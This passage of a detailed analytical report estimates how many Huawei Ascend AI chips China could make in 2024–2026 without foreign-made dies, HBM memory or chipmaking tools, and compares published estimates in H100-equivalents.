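Five good scanners could print enough logic dies for 1.2 million 910Cs a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for all of Huawei's 2026 chips. Comparing five machines with ASML's 130 makes China's position look worse than it is in one respect, because AI chips need only a small part of the world's lithography capacity. The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is how well the five machines work.

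The ceiling would double at 330 wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's best machines. Tom's Hardware cites a count of about 19 multipatterning masks for a 7nm-class process without extreme ultraviolet, and dividing by 19 instead of 60 would triple the ceiling. But those 19 cover only the finest layers, up to the second level of wiring. The coarser layers also need printing, and China has few proven scanners of its own even for those, so 60 may be too low for a fab that has lost its foreign machines.

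### From the ceiling to a plausible number

For 2026 the discount is simple. The first scanners are still in validation, so they printed few if any dies that Huawei could sell.

Sharing and reliability could both lower the 2027 ceiling of 3.7 million. Three chipmakers are due to receive machines, and an even split would leave SMIC with a third of them. A new scanner is also likely to be slower than a mature one and to spend more time stopped for adjustment.

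Alignment is harder to estimate and could matter most. In multipatterning, a small overlay error can leave two wires touching or a connection missing. The losses multiply. If 95% of dies survive the alignment of each of the 19 finest masks, then 0.95^19, or 38%, survive all of them. At 99% per mask the result is 83%, and at 90% it is only 13%. (This treats the errors as independent. In reality a badly aligned wafer may lose many dies at once.)

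| Step | Assumption | 910Cs in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Scanners work as well as SMIC's ASML machines | 3.7 million |
| Sharing | SMIC gets one-third | 1.2 million |
| Reliability | Half the speed and half the uptime | 310,000 |
| Alignment | 95% of dies survive each fine mask | 120,000 |

All three discounts are guesses, and no published measurement supports them. Raising only the alignment figure from 90% to 99% changes the last row from about 42,000 to 255,000. The table also assumes a full year of SMIC production on machines that the company may not use in production until late 2027, and it leaves no wafers for phones.

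Even the 120,000 figure would not pass the tool-removal test, because it depends on the rest of the fab keeping its foreign machines. Each scanner needs a matching track to handle the photoresist, and Kingsemi's best tracks are only for 28nm-class production. Until a Chinese track works at 7nm, the new scanners will need foreign tracks to make 7nm chips. On present evidence, China could print no Ascend dies entirely on its own tools in 2026, and the number will probably be zero or close to it in 2027.

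The new scanners would be just as unusable without foreign photoresist, which the test leaves in place. Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) supply 72.5% of the photoresist for argon fluoride lasers. Nata Opto-electronic has built a production line in China that can make 50 tons a year, but it has sold little from it. Another Chinese supplier, Xuzhou B&C, says its immersion products cover 45nm to 28nm and can be extended to 14nm. Its chairman expects China to need another five years to mass-produce its most important advanced photoresists.

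Late deliveries of components, many of them Japanese, limited Aishengna to about five machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Baumgartner's June text requires officials to consider controls on deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics as well as finished tools. If such controls covered Aishengna's suppliers, the company would find it much harder to build 20 machines in 2027.

A production line using only Chinese tools is more realistic at 28nm, where the scanner needs a single exposure and Chinese versions of the track and photoresist exist. Such a line could make controllers and many other useful chips, but not Huawei's current Ascend designs.

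Measurement tools, atomic layer deposition and memory are also limits at 7nm. CXMT also uses ASML scanners to print its memory, including the ordinary memory that the 950PR probably uses in place of HBM. If foreign tools were removed from every Chinese fab, even a successful all-Chinese logic line would have no new memory for its chips unless CXMT also had some of the first domestic scanners, and tracks to go with them, in operation.

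## The full subtraction for 2024, 2025 and 2026

Huawei shipped about 500,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. Epoch AI compared several counts for the first two years. For 2024, most analysts put the 910B alone at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times put it at 200,000. For 2025, Bernstein's total was 700,000 and SemiAnalysis's was 805,000. Bernstein expected equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis expected four times as many 910Cs as 910Bs. The 910C is more than twice as fast, so SemiAnalysis's total has 15% more chips but over 40% more computing power.

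The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000 chips. Epoch AI suggests it may count only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. It must include chips with foreign memory, because China made hardly any HBM in 2025, but 200,000 is a plausible number of Ascends with SMIC dies.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips do arithmetic faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so a fair comparison uses the same format for both chips. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit format where it can, but the 910C doesn't support that format, so the comparison with the H100 uses 16-bit speeds for both. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second.

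| Chip | Peak speed | H100's speed in that format | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 280–400 (16-bit) | 989 | 0.28–0.40 |
| 910C | 780–800 (16-bit) | 989 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 950PR, 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1,979 | 0.51 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chips at 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 (90% range 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). For 2026, the total is 880,000 H100-equivalents: 430,000 910C chips equal about 340,000, and 1.07 million 950 chips equal about 540,000. Huawei's chip count grows by 88% in 2026 but its computing power grows by only 66%, because most of that year's chips are 950s, which are weaker than the 910C.

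The 950 runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no special hardware for. Counting the 950 at that speed would make it equivalent to about one H100 and would lower the share of 2026 computing power that depends on foreign memory from 43% to 30%.

### The ledger

The next table shows the number of Ascends left after each test, with a range in brackets and a confidence level. The ranges below the first row don't include uncertainty in the headline figure. "High" confidence means a result outside the range would be surprising, and "low" means the range depends partly on guesses.

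| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 500,000 (400,000–510,000), medium | 800,000 (700,000–810,000), medium | 1.5 million (640,000–2 million), medium |
| Die removal | 100,000 (0–220,000), low | No best estimate (280,000–805,000), low | 1.35 million (1.35–1.5 million), medium |
| Memory removal | 0 (0–10,000), high | 0 (0–20,000), high | 990,000 (750,000–1.1 million), medium |
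| Die and memory removal | 0 (0–10,000), high | 0 (0–20,000), high | 990,000 (750,000–1.1 million), medium |
| Service cut-off from 1 January | 500,000 (450,000–500,000), medium | 800,000 (720,000–800,000), medium | 1.3 million (1–1.5 million), low |
| Tool removal, with foreign dies and memory gone too | 0, high | 0, high | 0, high |

The import freeze has no row because it would barely change output in its first year.

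The number of chips left in 2024 after removing foreign-made dies depends on SMIC's output, for which there is little evidence. Suppose SMIC started 1,500 wafers a month for Ascends, the rate implied by JP Morgan's forecast for 2025, and 20% of the dies worked. It would have made 270,000 good dies in a year, enough for about 220,000 910Bs after packaging losses. It probably started fewer wafers in 2024, and some of them would have become chips only in 2025. The 100,000 figure is a guess between zero and that ceiling. Across that range, most of Huawei's output that year, and possibly nearly all of it, used TSMC dies.

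Few TSMC dies were left by 2026. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis counted about 50,000 910Cs in 2024, so nearly all the other Ascends that year were 910Bs. With that mix, Huawei used 2.52 million dies in 2024 and 2025. If it used TSMC's first, 380,000 of its 2.9 million TSMC dies remained for 2026, enough for 150,000 910Cs. If Huawei had only two million TSMC dies, as CSIS counts, they would have run out during 2025, and excluding them would not reduce the 2026 figure.

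Subtracting chips that use foreign memory leaves almost nothing in 2024 or 2025, because the 910B and 910C both need HBM and CXMT had shipped very little. The 10,000 and 20,000 left for those years are allowances for trial batches. In 2026, the subtraction leaves 750,000 units of the 950PR, which has no HBM, and about 240,000 of the 950DT, which uses Chinese HBM. At 0.505 H100-equivalents each, these 990,000 chips equal 500,000 H100s, slightly less than Huawei's whole output in 2025.

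That remainder could be lower. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relayed a report that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. After stacking and packaging, much of that memory would reach finished chips only in 2027, which could leave just the 950PRs. No teardown has ruled out foreign memory in the 950PR. If its memory is foreign, only the 240,000 950DTs would remain, so the range does not cover every possibility.

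Losing service on imported tools would have done little harm in 2024 or 2025, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and Korean memory for both years and needed Chinese factories only for packaging. The lower ends of those ranges allow for a 10% loss in packaging, which is a guess. In 2026 Huawei needed SMIC. Suppose SMIC's scanners failed steadily over 12 months and it cut all its products equally. Chips already in packaging would keep coming for two months, so the first-year loss of Ascends would be about 35%. If SMIC gave Ascends priority over phone chips, the loss would be at most about 13%. The memory fabs would lose service too, but HBM and the ordinary memory for the 950PR together need only a small part of CXMT's capacity.

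Excluding chips made with imported tools leaves no domestic output in 2024, 2025 or 2026, because China's own immersion scanners were still in validation at the end of 2026. The 950PR is excluded too, even though it avoids HBM. Zakaria expects CXMT to print its newer memory with the same kind of multipatterning that SMIC uses, which needs good deep ultraviolet scanners.

### Working 2025 in both orders

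The share of the 2025 loss due to foreign dies depends on how many dies SMIC could have made instead. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for almost 1.5 million Ascends, but they also wrote that Huawei could have shipped 1,175,000 with enough memory. The two figures are consistent if only SMIC's dies are counted and 80% of packages work. JP Morgan's forecast was much lower, at 600,000 to 650,000 dies. The midpoint, 625,000 dies, would make about 275,000 chips in the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected.

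The table starts from 805,000 chips and removes the TSMC dies and the foreign memory in each order.

| SMIC's output | Dies first | Then memory | Memory first | Then dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million dies (SemiAnalysis) | 0 | −805,000 | −805,000 | 0 |
| 625,000 dies (JP Morgan) | −530,000 | −275,000 | −805,000 | 0 |

On SemiAnalysis's numbers, it makes no difference whether TSMC's dies or Korean memory is subtracted first, because SMIC had spare dies and memory limited output. On JP Morgan's numbers, subtracting TSMC's dies first removes two-thirds of Huawei's output, but subtracting them after the memory removes nothing more, because the chips that would have used those dies already can't be made without the memory.

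The separate losses cannot be added here either, because the sum counts twice every chip that needed both a TSMC die and Korean memory. On JP Morgan's numbers, the sum is 1,335,000 chips, which is 530,000 more than Huawei shipped.

To get a single split, one could average the results from the two orders of subtraction, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This would assign 265,000 of the lost chips to dies and 540,000 to memory. The average is a reasonable way to attribute the loss but a poor guide to policy, because blocking only memory would have stopped all 805,000 chips.

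The order of subtraction matters less in 2026. Subtracting the TSMC dies first removes 150,000 910Cs, and subtracting foreign memory next removes another 360,000 chips. Subtracting foreign memory first removes all 510,000 at once, including every 910C. The leftover TSMC dies can't be used because they don't fit the 950.

The years are also linked because memory can be stored for later use. If Huawei had made 400,000 fewer 910Bs in 2024 for lack of TSMC dies, it would have saved about two million HBM stacks, enough for 200,000 910Cs once SMIC could supply the dies. The lost 910Bs were worth about 136,000 H100-equivalents, and the later 910Cs would have been worth about 158,000, because a 910C is faster than two typical 910Bs. Over several years, removing the TSMC dies might therefore have delayed Huawei's computing power more than it reduced it, but only if SMIC did as well as SemiAnalysis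 thought.

### What Huawei could do to make up the losses

The ledger mostly holds Huawei's product mix fixed, but Huawei could make fewer phone chips. To match its 2025 shipments without any TSMC dies, Huawei would have needed 1.2 million more dies than JP Morgan forecast it would have. At 35 good dies per wafer, that is 34,000 wafers a year, or about 2,800 a month. The same wafers could have made about 11 million phone processors at a 70% yield.

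A company that ships tens of millions of phones could make that sacrifice, though it would be painful. Patel and colleagues thought a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce over a million Ascend dies. This is roughly right for the capacity they assumed, since 5% of 45,000 wafers a month gives about 950,000 dies a year. If SMIC made only 20,000 wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources suggest, a million dies a year would need 12% of its capacity.

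The switch would also have taken time. JP Morgan estimates eight months from blank wafer to finished module, according to Tom's Hardware, so only wafers that SMIC started by about the end of April 2025 could have become chips that year. Unexpectedly losing the die bank in January 2025 would therefore have reduced that year's output even if Huawei had been willing to give up the phones. By 2026, Huawei could have replaced the dies completely.

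Replacing foreign HBM is harder, but Huawei could make more 950PRs with ordinary memory in place of its 910Cs. After using the 380,000 TSMC dies, it needs about 695,000 SMIC dies for the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. If SMIC used those wafers for 950 dies, Huawei could make another 440,000 to 710,000 950PRs, depending on how many defects the newer process has. They would be worth 220,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, against the 380,000 lost with the foreign memory. (This assumes that SMIC can switch its lines from one process to the other.)

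So with a year's notice, Huawei might recover most of its lost peak speed. But the 950PRs would need 56 to 91 million gigabytes of ordinary memory when memory was scarce and expensive, and customers would have to want that many chips with slow memory. Epoch AI notes that the memory specifications in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 show no sign of such a plan.

### How much a chip without HBM should count

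Three-quarters of the 990,000 chips left in 2026 are 950PRs, so the result depends heavily on how they are valued. Their slow memory limits them more when generating answers than when processing prompts. Peak arithmetic therefore overstates their value for generating answers, and memory bandwidth is a better measure. The last row of the table divides each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB per second.

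| Measure | Headline | Foreign HBM removed | 950PRs removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 990,000 | 240,000 |
| H100-equivalents by peak speed | 880,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 1.15 million | 645,000 | 290,000 |

Removing foreign HBM leaves about 56% of output, measured by either peak speed or bandwidth. Also excluding the 950PRs leaves 14% of the peak speed and 25% of the bandwidth.

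Excluding the 950PRs altogether is too harsh. A compromise is to count each one as 0.4 of a 950DT, the ratio of their memory speeds. The remainder would then equal 540,000 950DTs, or about 270,000 H100-equivalents. This discount is probably fair for generating answers but too large for processing prompts.

Chinese buyers seem to want the 950PR. RTHK (2026) carried a report in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, and that technology companies liked its faster responses and better compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA software. Most of Huawei's AI chip orders for the year were for the 950PR, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion, and this 60% growth is closer to the growth in H100-equivalents than to the growth in chips.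 However, buyers had few alternatives because many of Nvidia's chips were banned from sale in China.

Other measures can change the result even more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on a new index that includes memory and the links between chips, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The bandwidth row above leaves out those links, which are one of Huawei's strengths.

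### Trying other inputs for 2026

The next table recalculates what remains in 2026 without foreign dies or foreign memory. The SemiAnalysis and Grunewald rows combine each source's own forecast of CXMT's HBM output with Epoch AI's assumptions about packaging yield, Huawei's share and the smaller supplier XMC.

| Inputs | What limits output | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Memory | 990,000 | 500,000 |
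| Epoch AI, but no Chinese HBM in time | Memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's HBM forecast | Memory | 1.08 million | 545,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's HBM forecast, no 950PRs | Memory | 330,000 | 170,000 |
| Grunewald's HBM forecast | Memory | 1.83 million | 925,000 |
| JP Morgan's die forecast | Logic dies | 480,000–770,000 | 240,000–390,000 |

Grunewald's forecast implies more chips without any foreign memory than Epoch AI expects with it. That would make foreign HBM almost irrelevant to Huawei, which is hard to reconcile with the grey-market prices of late 2026. Using SemiAnalysis's forecast barely changes Epoch AI's result as long as the 950PRs are still counted. SemiAnalysis's own total for chips with Chinese memory was far lower, largely because the firm dismissed the kind of chip that the 950PR turned out to be.

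Forecasts of SMIC's die output matter much less than their wide spread suggests. Grunewald's 9.4 million dies and Epoch AI's lower requirement give the same number of chips, because memory runs out first in both cases. JP Morgan's forecast is the exception, because its 800,000 to 850,000 large dies, or about 2,000 wafers a month, would limit production of the 950 to about 770,000 chips. If JP Morgan was right, the headline figure of 1.5 million was too high, since there were too few TSMC dies left to make up the difference.

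The headline figure could be wrong. Gulf News carried a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including enough for 600,000 910Cs. At an 80% packaging yield, those 910Cs would use 1.5 million of the dies, and total output would be about 640,000 chips. Nearly all of them would need foreign HBM, so excluding those that do would leave only about 40,000. The later plan for 750,000 950PRs has made this scenario unlikely, but the scenario shows that the mix of chips can matter more than the total.

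At the high end, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed two million chips for 2026 as a deliberately aggressive case. Its equally aggressive figure for 2025 was 800,000, which was double the highest public estimate at the time and is now roughly the accepted number. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million also matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

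The planned 950PR chips are the part of the headline total most exposed to delay. RTHK's sources expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments only in the second half of the year. If a third of the planned chips slipped into 2027, the headline total and the remainder after memory removal would both fall by 250,000 chips, or about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

### Adding Cambricon and the other designers

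Cambricon is the easiest rival to add because it publishes sales figures. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Each chip is equivalent to about 0.26 of an H100, so the 2025 sales add 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of Huawei's total. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 of the 590 and its successor, the 690. At the 590's speed, those 300,000 would add about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 9%. The 690 should be faster, but Cambricon did not expect to mass-produce it until the second half of the year.

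SMIC makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590, according to Epoch AI, so the chip would still count after foreign-made dies are removed. But each one has 80 GB of HBM, which was almost certainly foreign in 2024 and 2025. Adding Cambricon therefore raises the number of chips with Chinese dies but has little effect on the number with Chinese memory. In 2026, Huawei's rivals together would get a quarter of CXMT's output on Epoch AI's assumptions, or about 350,000 stacks. If each chip needed five, that would be enough for 56,000 Siyuan 590s, worth 15,000 H100-equivalents, and would raise the remainder of 500,000 by 3%.

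The other designers could change the result more, in either direction. ChinaTalk's cumulative count gives Alibaba's T-Head about 70,500 H100-equivalents, about as many as Cambricon and Hygon together, but the origin of T-Head's dies and memory is mostly unknown. For 2024 and 2025, Huawei has practically nothing left after the memory subtraction, so even a few tens of thousands of simple chips with ordinary Chinese memory would make up most of China's total. For 2026, the same chips would barely change the total. Rivals that want more SMIC wafers or CXMT memory have to take them from Huawei, so adding their most optimistic plans to Huawei's would count the same supplies twice.

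## How published estimates treat foreign dies, memory and tools

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make at most 300,000 Ascends in 2026 if it had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for the same year, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market. All three could be right, because they measure different things. Five questions help in comparing these and other estimates.

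| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Does "domestic" refer to the company that designed the chip, printed it, packaged it or sold it? | Huawei designed and sold every 910C, but outside examiners have reported only TSMC dies inside. |
| Does the author count dies, finished chips, revenue or computing power? | A million 910C dies make at most 500,000 chips, worth about 400,000 H100s. |
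| Is the number capacity, production or shipments? | A wafer that SMIC starts in December may not be in a finished chip until August. |
| If it is a percentage, what is the total? | Chinese companies' market share rises when Nvidia sells less in China, even if Chinese fabs make nothing extra. |
| Which of the five removal tests has the author applied? | Removing foreign HBM cuts Epoch AI's 2026 estimate from 1.5 million chips to 990,000. |

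### SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and Grunewald

Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 for 2025 includes every Ascend chip Huawei shipped, whoever made the dies and memory, and they say it would be much lower without TSMC's dies. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 includes only the 910Cs that Huawei could finish with HBM from CXMT, assuming no smuggling. Much of the drop between the two estimates comes from leaving out foreign memory, so reading them as a series would exaggerate any fall in Huawei's output.

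Epoch AI's total for 2026 is at least five times as high, but most of the gap disappears when both estimates cover the same chips.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all Ascends | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Epoch AI, no foreign HBM | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI, only chips with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, only chips with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |

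The last two rows match in chip count but differ in computing power because Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would build 910Cs, while Epoch AI assumes the weaker 950DT. Patel and colleagues also divided about 2 million memory stacks by eight per chip to get 250,000 chips, setting nothing aside for failed packages or Huawei's rivals. With Epoch AI's assumptions (75% of CXMT's output for Huawei and 80% packaging yield), the same stacks would be enough for 150,000 910C chips, worth about 120,000 H100s. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for computing power, but the match is partly coincidental because the two estimates start from different amounts of memory.

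The remaining chip is the 950PR, which has slower memory. Patel and colleagues left such chips out. Epoch AI counts 750,000 of them but excludes them from its baseline for Chinese memory, which makes that baseline stricter than the memory-removal test. Whether these chips are included affects a popular comparison with Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output is 3.8% of that with all its chips, 2.2% without those that use foreign HBM, and 0.5% with only those that use Chinese HBM.

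*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimates that a million of Nvidia's H200s would give China about four times the computing power it could manufacture domestically that year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is half of Epoch AI's figure without foreign HBM, and twice its figure when the 950PRs are also excluded. The estimates may differ because the two organisations expected different numbers of 950PRs.

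Grunewald counts dies and puts those made abroad by proxy in a separate category, so the forecast of 9.4 million good dies for Huawei in 2026 already excludes foreign-made dies. It is easy to misquote as a forecast of chips. After packaging losses, those dies would make 3.8 million 910Cs, but the HBM Grunewald forecasts would be enough for only about 525,000 of them, on Epoch AI's assumptions about sharing and packaging.

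### The Commerce Department's 200,000

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned Congress not to take comfort in the number. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* gives his words in full.

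The 200,000 figure was an upper limit on Huawei's capacity, but reports soon repeated it without its qualifications. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) wrote that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" Ascends. By December the Council on Foreign Relations was describing the figure as the number of AI chips that China as a whole would make.

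Kessler's wording suggests that his 200,000 covered all Ascends. If so, it was too low by a factor of four. Huawei shipped 812,000 AI accelerators in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. But the department knew about the TSMC dies and may have left them out on purpose. If it did, 200,000 and 805,000 are compatible, as the next table shows. The table assumes the same mix of 910Bs and 910Cs in each row and includes dies lost in packaging.

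| Ascends in 2025 | Chips | Dies used |
|---|---|---|
| With SMIC dies (Commerce's maximum) | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| With TSMC dies (the rest) | 605,000 | 1.37 million |
| Total (SemiAnalysis) | 805,000 | 1.82 million |

The first row is fairly close to JP Morgan's forecast of 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese fabs, since some of those dies would not have become chips until 2026.

Patel and colleagues would reject this reconciliation. They called Kessler's figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark", mainly because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. But they expected this to be possible "as soon as early next year", and Kessler's figure was for 2025, which weakens their argument. Their forecast of about 2.5 million SMIC dies in 2025 is a more direct challenge.

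That is more than five times the 450,000 in the table. Both numbers now refer to dies that SMIC printed in 2025, so different definitions can't explain the gap. The public evidence leans towards the lower number. Nobody outside China has reported a SMIC die in a 910B or 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C it follows, which could mean that SMIC made few or none of the earlier chips. The dispute is still open, though, because a switch to smaller dies for better yield would also explain the drop in processing power, and Huawei may have stored SMIC's dies for lack of memory.

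The Council on Foreign Relations makes the two sides look closer than they are. It says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The council seems to have used the 2026 forecast for 2025. It also compares possible H200 exports with what China could "produce domestically", even though it suspects that TSMC made most or all of the 910B and 910C dies. If that suspicion is right, the 2025 part of its domestic total would be close to zero without TSMC's dies.

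### What a 90% market share means

TrendForce's 90% is a share of sales in China, based on the nationality of the company that designed the chip, so a 910C with two TSMC dies and Korean memory counts fully as Chinese. The vendor data support the claim that most new Chinese deployments use domestically designed hardware, but not the inference Tom's Hardware draws from the shift away from Nvidia, that this hardware is also "produced domestically".

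TrendForce's forecasts of the domestic share for 2026 also rose quickly. In December, TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) put it at 50%. In June, TrendForce expected chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to take 56% of the AI server market and chips designed by Chinese internet companies another 23%, for a total of 79%, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). In August, TrendForce forecast nearly 90%.

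Chinese fabs did not come close to doubling their planned output in those eight months. If the December forecast left out the internet companies' own chips, the comparable figures are 50% and 56%, a small change. The June and August forecasts may also cover different markets, since one is for AI servers and the other is for high-end chips.

Much of the rest probably comes from Nvidia. The December forecast appeared the day after Washington announced that it would allow H200 sales, when TrendForce expected Chinese buyers to want them. By August, TrendForce considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain, although, according to Legis1, Kessler had confirmed in July that the first chips were shipping.

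DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026. The table assumes that each chip is equivalent to half an H100 on average, and that the only foreign AI chips China imports are H200s.

| H200s imported | Chinese share of chips | Chinese share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250,000 | 89% | 81% |
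| 1 million | 68% | 51% |

Chinese output is the same in every row. The middle row uses IFP's figure for the H200s that Nvidia had made for China by early March, and the last row uses roughly the most that IFP thought the American rule would permit. The share can also be high during a severe shortage. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging as "severely constrained" and the gap between demand and supply as widening.

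The published shares differ even for 2025, which is already over. Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026) gives Chinese companies nearly 41%, based on data from the research firm IDC. The shipments that Tom's Hardware lists add up to the same share, 1.64 million Chinese cards out of 4 million. TrendForce puts the share at 66%. The investment bank Bernstein puts it at 58%, or $16 billion, according to a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

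Prices may explain part of the difference. Bernstein's numbers imply that foreign companies sold about $11.6 billion of AI chips in China, or $4,900 for each of the 2.36 million foreign cards in the shipment data. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, puts the price of Nvidia's H20 in China at about $12,100, so many of the foreign cards were probably much cheaper models. At the H20's price, $11.6 billion would buy 955,000 cards, and the 1.64 million Chinese cards would then be 63% of the market, close to TrendForce's figure. However, this calculation still counts all the Chinese cards, and some of those are cheap too. DIGITIMES's growth rate implies that only about 900,000 Chinese cards counted as high-end in 2025.

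### Self-sufficiency ratios from banks

A self-sufficiency ratio usually compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, while a market share compares Chinese companies' sales with all sales. The two differ whenever buyers can't get all the chips they want. Bernstein has published both.

Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* ("Big report on China's AI chips") projected that the market's "localization ratio" would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, as Chinese chips improved and domestic 7nm capacity grew. Its later forecast for 2026 was higher, at around 80% for all Chinese companies combined, according to Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) gives shares of about 50% for Huawei, 12% for AMD and 8% for Nvidia. However, the forum post reports that Bernstein expected $19 billion of Chinese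 supply and $37 billion of demand, apparently also for 2026, so Chinese supply would meet only 51% of demand.

Both percentages can be true at once. If $19 billion of Chinese chips make up 80% of sales, total sales are about $24 billion, and buyers go without another $13 billion of chips they wanted.

Bernstein expects $91 billion of supply and $88 billion of demand in 2028, which it gives as a ratio of 104%. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* overstates the surplus, which is only about $3 billion. In the same forecast, Chinese companies sell $82 billion at home, or 93% of demand. China would still import the other $6 billion, and Chinese companies would have to export or store their remaining $9 billion of supply.

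Morgan Stanley has become more optimistic too. index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips* reports an earlier forecast that China's self-supply ratio for AI GPUs would rise from 33% in 2024 to 76% in 2030, when the market would be worth $51 billion. Chan and colleagues raised the 2030 figures to 86% and $67 billion, which increases implied domestic sales that year by almost half, from $39 billion to $58 billion.

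The bank's analysts count chips made abroad as "domestic". They recommend shares in Iluvatar, a Shanghai chip designer, partly because TSMC makes some of its chips legally, and they describe it as a beneficiary of domestic substitution. The American rule of 19 November 2026 has since made that supply less certain. Their cost table adds a 20% "import cost markup" to nine of the 14 Chinese chips it covers, including the 910B, the 910C and Cambricon's 590, but none to the 950PR. For the 910B and 910C, they also assume the same wafer price and yield as for Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made. They therefore seem to treat most of these chips as foreign-made when calculating costs, but as domestic when calculating self-sufficiency.

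Ratios based on revenue also change with prices. Suppose Chinese chips have half the market by value and their prices rise by 30%, about as much as the 950PR's price did in 2026. If foreign prices and all quantities stay the same, the Chinese share rises to 57%.

Morgan Stanley's wafer forecast conflicts with that of Patel and colleagues in a way that definitions can't explain. According to index.vn, Morgan Stanley expects China to make 20,000 wafers a month at 12nm and below by 2027 and 50,000 by 2030. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC alone to have capacity for 80,000 a month at 7nm and below in 2027. Morgan Stanley's 2027 figure is a quarter as large, even though it covers more companies and more process nodes. Unused capacity could explain some of the difference, but hardly all 60,000 wafers a month.

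Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis are much closer on wafers for AI chips. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the bank expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 of these wafers a month by 2027. SemiAnalysis's baseline gave Ascends at most 20,000. So they disagree mainly about how much capacity SMIC has left for phones and other chips. That disagreement would affect AI chip forecasts more if HBM became plentiful, because SMIC could then shift tens of thousands of wafers a month to Ascends under SemiAnalysis's estimate but not under Morgan Stanley's.

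### Does any estimate remove the foreign tools?

No published estimate seems to show what China's AI chip output would be without the foreign chipmaking tools already installed there. Two web searches found none, but they did not cover preprint collections or news archives, so one may exist. The table shows how the main estimates treat foreign dies, memory and tools.

| Estimate | Foreign dies | Foreign HBM | Installed foreign tools |
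|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 805,000 chips in 2025 | Included | Included | Included |
| Patel and colleagues, up to 300,000 in 2026 | Few or none needed | Removed | Included |
| Epoch AI, 1.5 million in 2026 | Included | Included | Included |
| Epoch AI, 240,000 in 2026 | Removed, if SMIC makes the 950 | Removed | Included |
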